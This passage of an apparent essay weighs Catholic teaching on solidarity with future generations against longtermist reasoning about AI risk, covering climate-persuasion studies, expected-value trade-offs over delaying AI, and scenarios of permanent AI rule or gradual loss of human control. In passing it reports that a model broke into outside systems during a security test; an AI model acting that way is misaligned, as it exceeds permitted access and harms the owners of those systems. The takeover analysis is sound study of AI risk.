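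These differences were small, and the encyclical may not have caused them. People with strong political opinions follow the news more closely, so they would have been more likely to hear about it. To check, Li and colleagues looked at 602 people they had interviewed both before and after the encyclical. The 175 who had learned of it in between did not become significantly more divided about climate change, though a small effect could easily go undetected in a group of that size. The interviews do show that most people's views changed little over those weeks.

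In *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020) used surveys from March and October 2015 to compare Catholics who went to church every week, the people Francis had the best chance of reaching, with everyone else. Support for action on climate change rose more among these Catholics. So did the belief that global warming is a religious issue, and those who had doubted that global warming was happening became more certain that it was. The evidence for the last two changes is weaker, because differences of that size would appear by chance about 7% and 8% of the time.

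They then asked which change was associated with greater support for action. Catholics who became more certain of the facts tended to want more done, while those who came to see climate change as a religious issue did not. Francis therefore seems to have done more to build support by telling Catholics that the planet was warming than by telling them what they owed, which is a problem for anyone who expects a better account of our duties to change what people support. But the finding is only a correlation within a small group, and those who newly saw climate change as a religious issue may already have supported action.

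Few of these researchers measured what people did. Myers, Roser-Renouf and colleagues (2017), in *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans*, asked about four kinds of activism in the spring and autumn of 2015. Among people who were already worried, those who had heard more of the pope's message became more willing to join a campaign and more likely to reward companies for their climate policies. The evidence that they became more likely to punish companies was weaker, and there was no clear evidence that they became more likely to contact government officials, which is harder. The message had no effect on people who were less worried. Everyone reported their own behaviour and how much they had heard, so the link could partly reflect people who say yes to most survey questions. Still, the pattern is close to what Wygnanski hopes for, which is to move people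 who already accept the argument.

Pacific Standard's *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict* describes an experiment with 1,212 American adults that avoids the problem of who happens to hear the news. A team led by Jonathon Schuldt of Cornell University briefly showed people a photograph of Francis, which made them more likely to call climate change a moral issue. The effect was particularly strong among Republicans. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but the photograph came without commentary, whereas conservatives who learned of the encyclical from the news often also learned that politicians and broadcasters they trusted had attacked it.

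A later review, summarised by Boston University (2022), found small and possibly temporary rises in concern about climate change and in the view that it is a moral issue. The evidence for an overall effect of the encyclical was correlational. The rises were modest given the letter's enormous publicity. They may also reflect the pope's popularity, his summary of the science and his concern for the poor, so the review doesn't show how much, if anything, the four paragraphs on future generations contributed.

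### Legacy, and the minority who take too much

Psychologists have studied more directly whether thinking about later generations changes how people behave, mostly by appealing to their wish to leave something good behind. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) call the evidence that such appeals promote climate action "suggestive but limited".

The best-known experiment is in *How Will I Be Remembered?* by Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015). They recruited 312 Americans online, according to Pacific Standard's *He Was a Fine Man—He Recycled*, and asked half of them to begin by writing a short essay about how they wanted to be remembered. Later, everyone could divide $10 between themselves and a charity called Trees for the Future. Grist's *Is legacy the key to climate action?* reports that those who had written the essay gave $3.34 on average, 45% more than the $2.31 the others gave. The share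 who gave anything was 70% in the first group and 61% in the second.

If the effect is real, an essay that takes a few minutes can raise donations by almost half. But when 24 groups of students in six countries repeated a related experiment, which tested whether a story about social status makes people favour greener products, they found no effect among 3,774 participants. That experiment tested a different motive, so it doesn't refute Zaval and colleagues, but it shows that one result with a few hundred people is not enough to establish the effect.

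The wish to be remembered well is also only loosely connected to solidarity. It resembles the appeal in paragraph 160 of *Laudato si'*, where Francis tells his readers that their own dignity is at stake, but a person can want admirers without believing that later people have a claim on anything. The wish also depends on somebody remembering, and hardly anyone expects to be remembered in five hundred years. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to think badly of us.

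In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues invented a game that made no appeal to players' feelings. Groups of five people play successive generations. The first group has a pool of 100 units, and each player may take up to 20. If the group takes no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next group. If it takes more, every later group gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another will follow. Later players cannot reward or punish earlier ones, so a selfish player should take 20.

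Most people were not selfish. In the first version, 68% of players took 10 units or fewer, which was their fair share. The pools collapsed all the same. Of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only four still had a full pool, and no pool survived to the fourth generation. If four players take 10 each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is gone. Suppose that each player has a 68% chance of taking a fair share, independently of the others. The chance that all five do so is

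0.68⁵ ≈ 0.15.

The chance that at least three of the five players take a fair share is about 81%. Hauser and colleagues therefore had each group vote on how much to take and required everyone to take the median of the five votes. Three moderate players could then overrule two greedy ones, and all 20 pools survived in every generation. Voting also seems to have made people more generous, as the share of fair players rose to 88%. Many people will apparently make a sacrifice only if they know that others cannot take advantage of it.

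When the vote bound only three of the five players, most of the benefit disappeared. In simulations based on the players' real choices, 84% of pools lasted fifteen generations if the vote bound everyone, and 1.5% if it bound only three.

Indifference, which Wygnanski considers the main obstacle, was not the main obstacle in this game. Most players cared enough about their successors to give up half of what they could have taken, without any theology or mention of legacy. A minority ruined the result until a rule restrained them. In a blog post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, the researchers ask whether voting made more people feel responsible for the future or only gave confidence to those who already did, and leave the question open. Either way, making the fair players more devoted would have done little good.

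The game is much easier than real life, however. The players knew exactly how much they could safely take, the sums were small, and the next generation would arrive soon if it arrived at all. Wygnanski's problem concerns people who will live centuries from now, and our sacrifices may or may not help them. Motives strong enough for the game could be too weak to make people sacrifice for them. Somebody also has to want the binding rule before it can exist, and solidarity may matter most at that point.

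### Appeals about AI

None of these researchers asked about AI, so their results on climate change do not show how people would respond to a similar appeal about AI. By 2015, Americans had been arguing about global warming along party lines for years. According to figures that Li and colleagues cite, 62% of Catholic Democrats and 24% of Catholic Republicans thought that humans were causing it. Francis could also tell doubters that climate scientists agreed with one another. If he influenced policy views mainly by changing beliefs about the facts, a pope who warns of an AI takeover has a harder task, because experts disagree about how likely one is.

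Polls from 2026 are only a starting point. In March, before Leo XIV published his encyclical on AI, a company that sells software to churches surveyed 1,500 Americans, 21% of them Catholic. Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) reports that the Catholics were open to AI as a tool for ministry but not as a substitute for human contact. OSV News' *Poll* describes a national poll taken shortly after the encyclical appeared, in which 65% of Americans said AI was advancing too fast. Without an earlier poll that asked the same people the same question, nobody can tell whether Leo influenced their views.

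Leo was the most popular public figure in that poll, which should help him persuade people. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017) studied responses to *Laudato si'* and concluded that people accepted or rejected its message according to how credible they found Francis. But Catholics can think well of their bishops and still ignore them. *Magnifica Humanitas is not so bad for digital minds*, an essay on Leo's encyclical, gives an example from November 2025, when more than 95% of the American bishops voted to oppose indiscriminate mass deportation. In a poll that month, 54% of Catholic voters supported deportations on a broad scale.

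A simple experiment could compare the motives directly. One group would read a paragraph about the world as a shared inheritance, a second about the trillions of people who might live, and a third about all generations as one body in Christ, while a control group would read nothing. Everyone would then divide $10 between themselves and an AI safety charity. The researchers would have to report the results for believers and unbelievers separately, because Wygnanski claims only that his motive will work for people who share his faith. They would also have to repeat the test some months later, because a motive that fades within a week would do little for future generations.

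## From climate to advanced AI: what carries over

Leo XIV extended the duty to future generations to AI without waiting for evidence about which appeals would move people. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. The date invites a comparison between AI and the industrial revolution, which *Rerum Novarum* addressed. The Vatican released the encyclical ten days later with an official notice, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In 2024, Wygnanski and Weiss had both counted AI among the dangers to later generations, but neither could speak for the Church.

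### How Leo makes the extension

In paragraph 76, Leo XIV teaches that solidarity requires people who make decisions about AI to consider future generations. This follows from Francis's earlier teaching that we owe solidarity to those who come after us, which already covers any decision about AI that affects them. If solidarity means working for the good of all and of each, a company can't meet this duty just by thinking about future generations and then doing what it had planned. It must at least not abandon them for somebody else's benefit.

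In paragraph 67, Leo counts algorithms and data among the goods meant for everyone. The universal destination of goods originally concerned land and its fruits, and Barry's secular version of it was weaker for things that people have made. People make algorithms and data too, but not from nothing. Developers train AI models on enormous amounts of writing, pictures and code, most of it by people who never worked for them and many of whom are dead. A company that trains a model on several centuries of other people's work can claim credit for the training, but it is harder to see why it should have an absolute right to everything that results.

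Algorithms are also easier to share than copper, because people can copy them a million times without using them up. There is no fixed stock to divide among 16,000 generations. The limits on access are secrecy, patents and the price of computer chips. But "meant for everyone" cannot mean that everyone must have a copy. Everyone should benefit from research on smallpox, but that doesn't require giving everyone a sample of the virus. The principle gives people a claim to the benefits of AI but doesn't settle who should hold the most dangerous systems.

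Leo goes furthest in paragraph 110, where he calls AI a new dimension of "our common home", Francis's name for the earth. If AI is part of that home, it is less like a tool than like the air or a city's street plan, which surrounds people whether or not they asked for it. A child born in 2040 will have no more choice about living with AI than about living with the climate. People who build the surroundings of others who cannot object have a responsibility that a toolmaker does not.

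AI also affects the environment directly. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI from the departments for doctrine and for culture, points out that "the cloud" consists of machines and cables, and that current AI models use vast amounts of energy and water and add to carbon emissions. AI could also help to forecast extreme weather and save energy. *Laudato si'* applies to these effects without any new argument. The Laudato Si' Action Platform's *Presentation of Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) likewise offers Leo's letter to Catholics already working on ecology. But a data centre's water use has little to do with extinction, loss of control or permanent domination. For those risks, the relevant part of *Laudato si'* is Francis's discussion of power.

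### Technological power in Laudato si'

Francis discusses technology in paragraphs 102 to 114. He begins by saying that people are right to be grateful for two centuries of inventions, including railways, electricity and modern medicine, and he finds beauty in an aeroplane or a skyscraper. In paragraph 104 he turns to the power that such knowledge gives, above all to those with the money to use it. He mentions the atomic bombs of 1945 and the technology with which totalitarian governments killed millions. He then asks who will hold this power, and warns that it is very dangerous for a small part of humanity to have it.

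Francis takes his explanation from Romano Guardini, a Catholic priest and philosopher who wrote about technology and power after the Second World War. Guardini thought that modern people had learned to gain power much faster than they had learned to use it well. Francis adds that they assume any increase in power is progress, as if goodness and truth automatically followed from it. He calls the resulting outlook the technocratic paradigm. People who hold it treat whatever is in front of them as material to control, and let efficiency and profit decide questions that are really about how to live.

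He then argues that technology is not neutral. It shapes how people live, often to suit the powerful, so a decision that looks purely technical can be a decision about what kind of society to have. If a council uses software to assign council houses, the software may shorten the queue, but it also determines whose need counts as urgent, and after ten years there may be nobody in the housing office who remembers doing it any other way. Francis thinks it has become very hard, though not impossible, to use technology without its logic taking over. People are still free to limit and direct it, and he asks them to slow down, while saying that nobody is proposing to go back to the Stone Age.

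This part of the encyclical applies to AI almost unchanged. In paragraph 54 of *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican warns that AI may promote the technocratic paradigm, which it describes as the belief that technology alone can solve all the world's problems. In paragraph 53, it objects to the concentration of power over AI in a few companies. Francis feared domination by a few in paragraph 104 of *Laudato si'*, and permanent domination would be the same danger with no way ever to remove them.

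Loss of control is different because Francis asks in whose hands the power will end up, and he assumes that it will be in somebody's. If people lost control of AI systems, the power would be in nobody's hands. This could be described as the technocratic paradigm carried to its end, since people who set out to control everything would have lost control of their own instrument. The description is a good one, but it does not explain how likely the outcome is. Companies with excellent values and no greed could still make a technical mistake. The remedy would then be better engineering, or not building the system, and a change of heart would help only if it made people more careful.

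### Whether Leo changed the teaching

Some critics think that Francis went wrong about technology and that Leo has corrected him. *Magnifica Anthropocene*, an essay by an ecomodernist in the Breakthrough Journal, compares the two encyclicals. Ecomodernists hold that people can use more advanced technology, such as nuclear power, to protect nature without giving up economic growth. In 2015, three of them complained that Francis condemned coal, oil and gas without admitting that poor countries must use more energy to escape poverty. The theologian Sally Vance-Trembath, the essayist's mother, defended Francis as a modern pope but thought he sometimes treated technology as a product of selfishness rather than as one human activity among others.

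The essayist finds Leo friendlier to technology, which Leo writes is not in itself "a force opposed to the human person" and has been part of human history from the beginning. He also sees a change in Francis, who in 2024 compared AI to a knife and to nuclear fusion, both of which people can use well or badly. On this reading, Leo sees the special danger of AI in dehumanisation, transhumanism and posthumanism. Transhumanists hope to use technology to take people beyond their present limits, and posthumanists reject the idea that human beings have a special place. Leo instead asks Catholics to adopt what Francis called a "situated anthropocentrism", in which human beings are special but live among other creatures and depend on them.

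The change is smaller than the essayist suggests. Francis praised technology at length in paragraphs 102 and 103. In the sentence the ecomodernists objected to, he rejects a *tyrannical* anthropocentrism "unconcerned for other creatures". Someone who believes that human beings are special can reject that too. The complaint about poverty deserves a better answer, because it carries over to AI. If AI can bring cheap medical advice to places without doctors, people who ask the world to slow down are asking the sick to wait. Francis himself said that today's poor cannot keep waiting.

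The essayist also compares how people received the two letters. He thinks many secular progressives welcomed *Laudato si'* as a way to recruit a billion Catholics to the climate movement, without taking its theology seriously, whereas AI researchers and effective altruists have engaged with Leo's claim that human beings are special. Effective altruists, whose movement includes many longtermists, try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. His main examples are two Anthropic employees, one of whom wrote about an unexpected urge to pray. These examples are thin evidence about thousands of people, and it would be easy to find environmentalists whose praise for Francis was sincere.

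The other employee, Chris Olah, and the Vatican differ on whether AI might have feelings. In a response to Leo's encyclical, Olah reported that researchers find internal states in AI models that function like joy, fear and grief, and said he did not know what this means. The Vatican departments express much less doubt in *Antiqua et nova*, where they call AI a tool and not a person and deny that any AI application can genuinely feel empathy. The question affects who counts among future generations, and including digital life makes Greaves and MacAskill's largest estimate of future lives a billion times larger. On the Vatican's account, no amount of software would have a share in what we leave to future generations.

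### Existential risk in Antiqua et nova

The two departments published *Antiqua et nova* on 28 January 2025, two weeks after Francis approved it. It has less authority than an encyclical, but it directly addresses the danger of extinction. In paragraph 101, *Antiqua et nova* reports that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" in technology that could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity itself, and says this danger "demands serious attention".

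The departments reach this conclusion after discussing weapons that can find and kill people without human intervention, which they think are a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction. They recall the Second Vatican Council's demand that people evaluate war with an entirely new attitude. In paragraph 102, they call the risks of AI "theoretical" and say that its misuse by people with malicious intentions is the more immediate concern, because AI extends human power and people have abused power in the past. In paragraph 103, they call for a clear stand against all uses of technology that inherently threaten human life and dignity.

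That order of priorities was defensible in early 2025 but now looks incomplete. Claude Mythos 5 broke into outside systems during a security test, although it was not a weapon and no malicious person was directing it, so the incident fits neither of the categories in paragraphs 101 and 102.

The departments come closer to this kind of case in paragraph 45, where they observe that people may become less able to control AI systems as the systems become more capable of learning independently. They also say that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can do great harm in pursuit of an assigned goal, as this one did on a small scale. Developers also train models rather than writing out their goals line by line, so a trained model may pursue a goal that nobody meant to assign.

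Together, paragraphs 45 and 101 contain most of the argument that worries Christiano: people may lose control of AI systems, and systems outside human control could threaten humanity. The Vatican leaves the reader to connect them. Its three paragraphs on existential risk and misuse concern the people a catastrophe would kill and do not mention later generations. Leo brings in those generations in paragraph 76. A Catholic who wants to argue that solidarity with future people is a reason for caution about an AI catastrophe therefore has to use both documents, and also has to address several ways in which AI differs from the climate.

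### A gift received and a thing made

Francis's argument from a shared inheritance may not seem to apply to AI. It started from the fact that the people now alive did not make the natural world, whereas people did make AI. People in 2200 will have lost something that was theirs if their predecessors ruin the oceans, but not if a developer never builds a certain model.

Catholics could reply that AI is a gift, since paragraph 37 of the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* describes all scientific and technological achievements as ultimately gifts from God. A believer can accept this, but it applies equally to anything people make, and it will not persuade anyone who does not believe in God.

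A better reply is that it doesn't matter who made the thing that does the damage. Engineers made the poisonous waste in the containers, but later people still have a complaint when it reaches their water. A man who builds a bonfire on his own land with his own wood must pay for his neighbour's house if the fire spreads. Likewise, people can wrong their successors with AI even if AI isn't part of the inheritance, because it could destroy something that is.

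This reply supports future people's claim to be protected from harm by AI, but not a claim to share in its benefits. The claim to benefits requires Leo's paragraph 67 and the less secure argument about things that people have made. It is also the weaker claim. Future people could say that an earlier generation robbed them if it left them a system that nobody can switch off, but they could hardly say so if it only took ten years longer than necessary to develop a useful one.

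### Consensus and disagreement among experts

In paragraph 23 of *Laudato si'*, Francis relies on "a very solid scientific consensus" that the climate is warming, and on studies that attribute most of the warming to human activity. No comparable consensus or body of studies exists for an AI catastrophe. Christiano's three-year estimate is about five hundred times the minimum that Greaves and MacAskill assume for the whole century, and the two estimates are of different events. A pope has no special knowledge for choosing between them.

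The contrast is a little less sharp than it looks, because the consensus of 2015 covered only what was already happening and why. When Francis looks ahead in paragraph 24, he says only that this century "may well" bring extraordinary climate change if present trends continue. He also accepts that scientists cannot find a definite cause for each extreme weather event. Nobody could know exactly how bad climate change would get, but he did not think people should wait to act until they knew.

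Francis's rule about irreversible damage in paragraph 186 also does not require proof, but it does require objective information that suggests such damage, and one expert's hunch hardly qualifies. The strongest objective information about AI comes from incidents such as the one with Mythos 5. They show that developers cannot yet foresee everything their models will do, but not that a stronger model would take over the world. The evidence seems good enough to put the burden of proof on people who build much stronger systems, though a reader who thinks such systems will be easy to control could reasonably disagree.

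Disagreement among experts is also a poor reason for confidence. Suppose that one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, and that you think the second is four times as likely to be right. Your own estimate should then be

(0.2 × 10%) + (0.8 × 0.1%) = 2.08%,

or about one in fifty, which is twenty times the sceptic's figure even though you mostly believe the sceptic. To treat the risk as negligible, you would have to be nearly certain that the first expert is wrong. A Catholic can reason in this way without accepting the total view, because the calculation combines opinions about one event and does not add up anyone's welfare.

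The calculation works only if the first expert's estimate deserves a weight of one fifth. Otherwise anyone could frighten a government by naming a large enough number. That weight should depend on the reasons behind the estimate and on whether the expert understands the technology, and Christiano does well on both. But no AI takeover has happened, so nobody can check his record of predicting them.

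The rule in paragraph 186 is also harder to apply to AI than to a dam. A dam's builders can demonstrate its safety by surveying the rock and calculating the water pressure, but nobody currently knows how to demonstrate the safety of a system more capable than the people testing it. Taken strictly, the rule would therefore forbid such systems until somebody finds a way, a problem Francis did not face when he wrote about mines and factories. Some people would welcome such a ban and others would call it unreasonable.

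### Gradual damage and sudden loss

Each tonne of carbon dioxide makes the climate slightly worse, so people can watch the damage grow, argue about it, and change course when the early effects alarm them. An AI catastrophe might happen all at once and leave nobody able to correct the mistake. There would then be no succession of generations each inheriting a slightly poorer world, the situation Francis had in mind throughout Laudato si'.

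But a risk can accumulate even when the harm does not. Suppose that one generation spends thirty years running a 1% risk each year of a catastrophe that would end human control over the future. The chance that it hands on a free world is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74.

In most years nothing bad happens, and the people responsible feel they have been proved right. By the end, they have still taken a total risk of about one in four with something that was not theirs alone. Each year of running the risk adds to the total, much as each year of emissions adds to warming, but warming can be measured with a thermometer and this risk has no equivalent.

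The distinction between slow and sudden harm also fails to separate climate change from AI. In paragraph 24, Francis describes how warming melts polar ice, which can release methane and cause more warming, so the climate need not change at a steady pace. And people could lose control of AI gradually. In paragraph 104 of *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican observes that humanity is increasingly ceding control of the world's resources to machines. A bank might first let an AI system recommend loans, then let it approve small ones, and finally dismiss the staff who could have overruled it. If thousands of institutions did the same, there might be no single day on which people lost control.

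A gradual loss fits Francis's account better than a sudden one, because people at every stage would inherit less than they should have. A sudden catastrophe that killed everyone would bring back the difficulty that nobody would be left to wrong, so Catholics would need the reasons against extinction that come from Aquinas. Yet caution beforehand matters most for a sudden catastrophe, because people may be able to repair a gradual loss after it begins, but they could not undo extinction.

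### Whether future generations are needed at all

Most people who will suffer the worst of climate change are not yet born, so an argument about climate has to mention them. With AI, people alive now have enough reason to object on their own behalf, so someone might conclude that future generations add only complicated philosophy to the case.

This is correct for many purposes. A politician who wants voters to worry about AI would do better to talk about their children than about the year 2500. Later generations become important when the living have something to gain from taking the risk.

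Suppose a woman expects to live another forty years. If developers hurry, there is a 10% chance of a takeover that kills her almost at once. Otherwise new medicines will give her twenty extra years. If the developers go slowly, the takeover will not happen, but the medicines will arrive too late for her. Her expected remaining years are

Hurry: 0.9 × 60 = 54

Go slowly: 40

If she cares only about how long she lives, she should want them to hurry. Most people alive might reason similarly and agree, perhaps in an honest vote. The argument from the complaints of the living would then be much weaker, because those who voted for the risk would have accepted it.

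People born a hundred years later would have the medicines whether or not the living hurry, so hurrying would not benefit them. It would only expose them, without their consent, to the risk of being born under the permanent rule of machines. The living would be like heirs who unanimously agree to bet the family estate at a casino because they need money now. Their agreement entitles them to bet their own shares, but not the shares of those who come later.

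The example is simplified, since real people also care about their grandchildren, and a slower approach would not remove all the risk. It also ignores people dying now who might have lived under a faster approach. Their claim is strong, and an argument from future generations should not neglect them. But the example shows that solidarity with future generations gives a separate reason for caution when people now alive are willing to gamble.

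Future generations also matter when harm is slow. In paragraph 44 of *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican says that the results of highly automated processes may become evident only in the medium to long term, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. If an AI system slowly weakens people's ability to govern themselves, the people who installed it may benefit from it and die before anyone notices the harm.

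### Self-government as an inheritance

The inheritance in *Laudato si'* consists mostly of soil, water, air, living species and a stable climate. An AI takeover might leave all of these in good condition. For example, an AI system that nobody could ever overrule or switch off might run the world's power stations cleanly, restore the forests and give everyone enough to eat. Future generations would then have the inhabitable planet that Francis says we owe them, but they could not decide for themselves how to live.

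Catholic teaching can recognize this loss, because just institutions are part of the common good. The Vatican document *Antiqua et nova* adds a reason that applies especially to AI. It says in paragraph 39 that only a human being is a moral agent, who can choose freely and answer for the choice. In paragraph 111 it quotes the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it unworthy of people to transfer responsibility to a machine. On this view, people who handed over all their important decisions to AI would lose something even if the decisions improved.

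A defender of the total view may find this hard to accept. If everyone has a welfare level of 60 under the machine and would have had 50 without it, the world with the machine contains more welfare. He can say that freedom makes people's lives go better and that the figure of 60 already includes this, but then he is only finding the example hard to imagine. If he accepts the figures, he has to prefer the world with the machine. Someone who thinks, as Grisez does, that justice and shared decisions are good in themselves can accept the figures and still reject the machine.

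Self-government is an unusual inheritance because people don't deplete it by using it, and it may well decay if they stop. Paragraph 112 of *Antiqua et Nova* quotes the novelist Georges Bernanos, who feared machines less than the growing number of people accustomed from childhood to want only what machines can give. Suppose an AI system writes a city's budget for fifty years and does it well. The city council would inherit the legal power to reject the budget but could no longer use it, because none of its members would ever have drawn up a budget or know how to judge one.

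The most serious objection is that most people who ever lived had no say in how they were governed, and the Church was comfortable with kings for much of its history. So it is doubtful that self-government is something each generation received and must pass on. One may reply that even people under a bad king kept the possibility of better government, because kings died, their heirs were sometimes kinder or weaker, and their subjects occasionally overthrew them. An AI system that governed indefinitely and could not be overthrown would take away that possibility, which every earlier generation passed on, however badly it was governed.

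Weiss's principle of options expresses this well. She meant it for natural and cultural resources, but it applies at least as clearly to political choices. It also distinguishes permanent rule by AI from ordinary delegation. Every generation makes decisions for the next, such as where to build its cities and what to put in its constitution, and people often let machines do things they could do themselves. Later generations can amend a constitution or stop using a machine. But if their predecessors leave them an arrangement they cannot change, they have the kind of complaint Francis describes.

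## Decisions about AI on which the two positions agree and part

Catholics and longtermists can both object to an arrangement that later people cannot change. Most decisions about AI are less clear-cut, because they require weighing drawbacks and probabilities, and avoiding one danger can mean accepting another. The five choices below are invented, as are any numbers without a named source. Each longtermist verdict is the one a strict defender of the total view would give. Many longtermists add limits to that view, which are described at the end.

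The most recent Catholic guidance is Leo XIV's (2026) *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI scientists on 30 October. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, the Pontifical Academy for Life organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, and the participants included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. Leo told them that the future of AI depends on human choices, that machines are tools and not persons, and that people must never delegate certain decisions. He also said that AI must serve the common good, and that the world needs institutions that can put known principles into practice.

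An address has less authority than an encyclical, but this one mostly restates *Magnifica Humanitas*. Leo mentions neither extinction nor later generations in his five points, so a Catholic has to add those from the two encyclicals.

### A ten-year delay

Suppose that governments could slow AI development by ten years, and that this would cut the risk of human extinction from 5% to 4%. On the total view, they should do it. Bostrom (2003), a philosopher who did much to start the study of existential risk, calculated that one percentage point less risk would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could live well for even one billion of them, one percent of that time is

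1% × 1 billion years = 10 million years.

A delay of ten years costs only a millionth as much.

Catholics have a different reason to favour the delay. The living would be risking something that also belongs to later people, and ten years is a short wait to reduce that risk. Leo accepts a slower pace in paragraphs 106 and 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, and Wysocki (2026) notes in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’* that he was talking about a pause long before the commotion over one in September 2026. Dulle (2026) reports in *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe* that Leo said on his flight home from France that month that "we can't just sit back". In October he told the scientists that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one "whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled" (English text quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Report from the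 Vatican*).

A few days before that flight, Leo XIV (2026), in *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences*, said that people cannot wait until disaster strikes to respond to climate change. He called this a question of solidarity between generations and asked scientists to consider from the outset what their choices may do to humanity, a request that also covers AI.

The delay has victims, however. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Over ten years this comes to

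170,000 × 3,650 ≈ 620 million deaths.

Cutting the risk by one percentage point saves about 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, in expectation. If faster AI would have prevented more than about 13% of those 620 million deaths, the delay causes more deaths among people now alive than it prevents.

Bostrom thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure ageing itself. He assumes that an average person has 40 years left without it and about 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately then lengthens her expected life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below

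1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If the new medicines add only twenty years, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If he assumes safety research lowers the risk over time, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and the research is slow.

These figures count only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom emphasises in his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he has left out the case for minimising existential risk, along with other things that matter. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads him as arguing mostly for haste, and finds that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Neither a longtermist nor a Catholic has to accept Bostrom's limits when deciding what people ought to do, since both think the living may not settle the matter by their own life expectancy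 alone.

A Catholic still has to take the 620 million deaths seriously, since Leo told the scientists that justice requires access to the benefits of innovation, including care. She can reply that many of them will die of illnesses doctors already know how to treat, and that slowing AI does not stop anyone from paying for the treatment. This is a good reply for malaria but not for Alzheimer's. Solidarity has no rule for how many years the sick should wait in exchange for one percentage point.

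Longtermists have a rule, but the answer depends on numbers that nobody knows. AI might protect people from other dangers, such as nuclear war. Bostrom describes a model in which Binder (2021) weighs the risk from AI against the risks that build up while people wait for it. Suppose that those other dangers carry a 2% chance of extinction during the ten extra years, and that AI would have removed them. The chance of surviving with the delay is then

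0.96 × 0.98 ≈ 94.1%,

which is worse than the 95% from hurrying. If the other dangers carry a chance of only 0.5%, the delay is better again, at 95.5%. *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, an essay on the same trade-off, finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, but warns that any such estimate is very speculative. Ord, in an interview with Wiblin (2026), lists fourteen mistakes that people make when they predict when AI will match human abilities, so it is also hard to know what a delay would be delaying.

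The two positions disagree about what to do after ten years, when a 4% risk of extinction remains. A defender of the total view would go ahead as soon as further waiting stopped improving humanity's chances. Francis's rule in paragraph 186 of *Laudato si'* would still require the developers to show that their system will not cause irreversible harm, and they have not shown this if they admit that it has a 4% chance of killing everyone.

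### One chance in a billion

A government has $1 billion. It can buy bed nets, which would save about 250,000 lives at the price of $4,000 each that Greaves and MacAskill use, or it can pay for AI research that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. The research saves eight people in expectation if only the living count. What it saves on the total view depends on how many people one expects to live in the future:

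| Expected future lives | Lives saved by the research, in expectation | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 100,000 | Bed nets |
| 250 trillion | 250,000 | Equal |
| 1 million trillion | 1 billion | Research |

Greaves and MacAskill treat the first and last of these population figures as cautious, yet the nets come out ahead under the first, and the research comes out ahead by 4,000 to one under the last. A finance minister who followed the total view would have to decide whether to let a quarter of a million people die based on a guess about how many people will live over the next million years or more.

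If the larger figure is right, he also has no reason to stop at a billion dollars. He should keep spending as long as each further billion buys the same reduction, until the cost begins to damage the future. In his 2003 article, Bostrom reduces the utilitarian's advice to one maxim, "Minimize existential risk!", but allows that a utilitarian who counted only present people and those who will exist anyway would have no such easy answer.

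Most Catholics would buy the nets, and I think it would be hard to call this a mistake.

The people who need the nets are among the poorest alive, and most of them are children whom malaria will soon kill. But if spending the same money on the research cut the risk of extinction by one in a hundred, it would save 80 million living people in expectation, and refusing to spend it would be absurd. One in a hundred is ten million times as large as one in a billion, and no Catholic text specifies where between them the research should take priority over the nets.

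A Catholic would probably rely on prudence, the virtue of applying principles well to particular cases, to decide how low a probability must be before it can be ignored. That is reasonable, since nobody can write a rule for every case in advance. But two prudent ministers could choose thresholds that differ by a factor of a thousand, and neither could show the other where she had gone wrong.

### Values that a few people choose

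In the third choice, five company directors offer the world a bargain. If everyone lets them fix the values of the most powerful AI system permanently, they can make it safe, and the risk of extinction falls from 10% to 2%. Suppose that life would have a value of 50 under values that people worked out together and could revise, and 48 under the directors' values. A defender of the total view compares

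No bargain: 0.90 × 50 = 45

Bargain: 0.98 × 48 ≈ 47

and accepts. He would refuse if life under the directors were worth less than about 45.9. MacAskill thinks that even a future in which humanity survives could easily lose most of its possible value, so a longtermist has good reason to expect a much lower figure. If the directors' mistakes cost humanity most of its potential, the bargain would itself be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. Still, this is an objection to the directors' probable mistakes. If they chose well enough, it would disappear.

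Leo's objection would remain. In paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas* he writes that a more moral AI is not enough if only a few people determine its morality. Even if those few were saints, they would have made a decision that was not theirs to make, because everyone else would live under values they had no part in choosing and later generations could never change those values.

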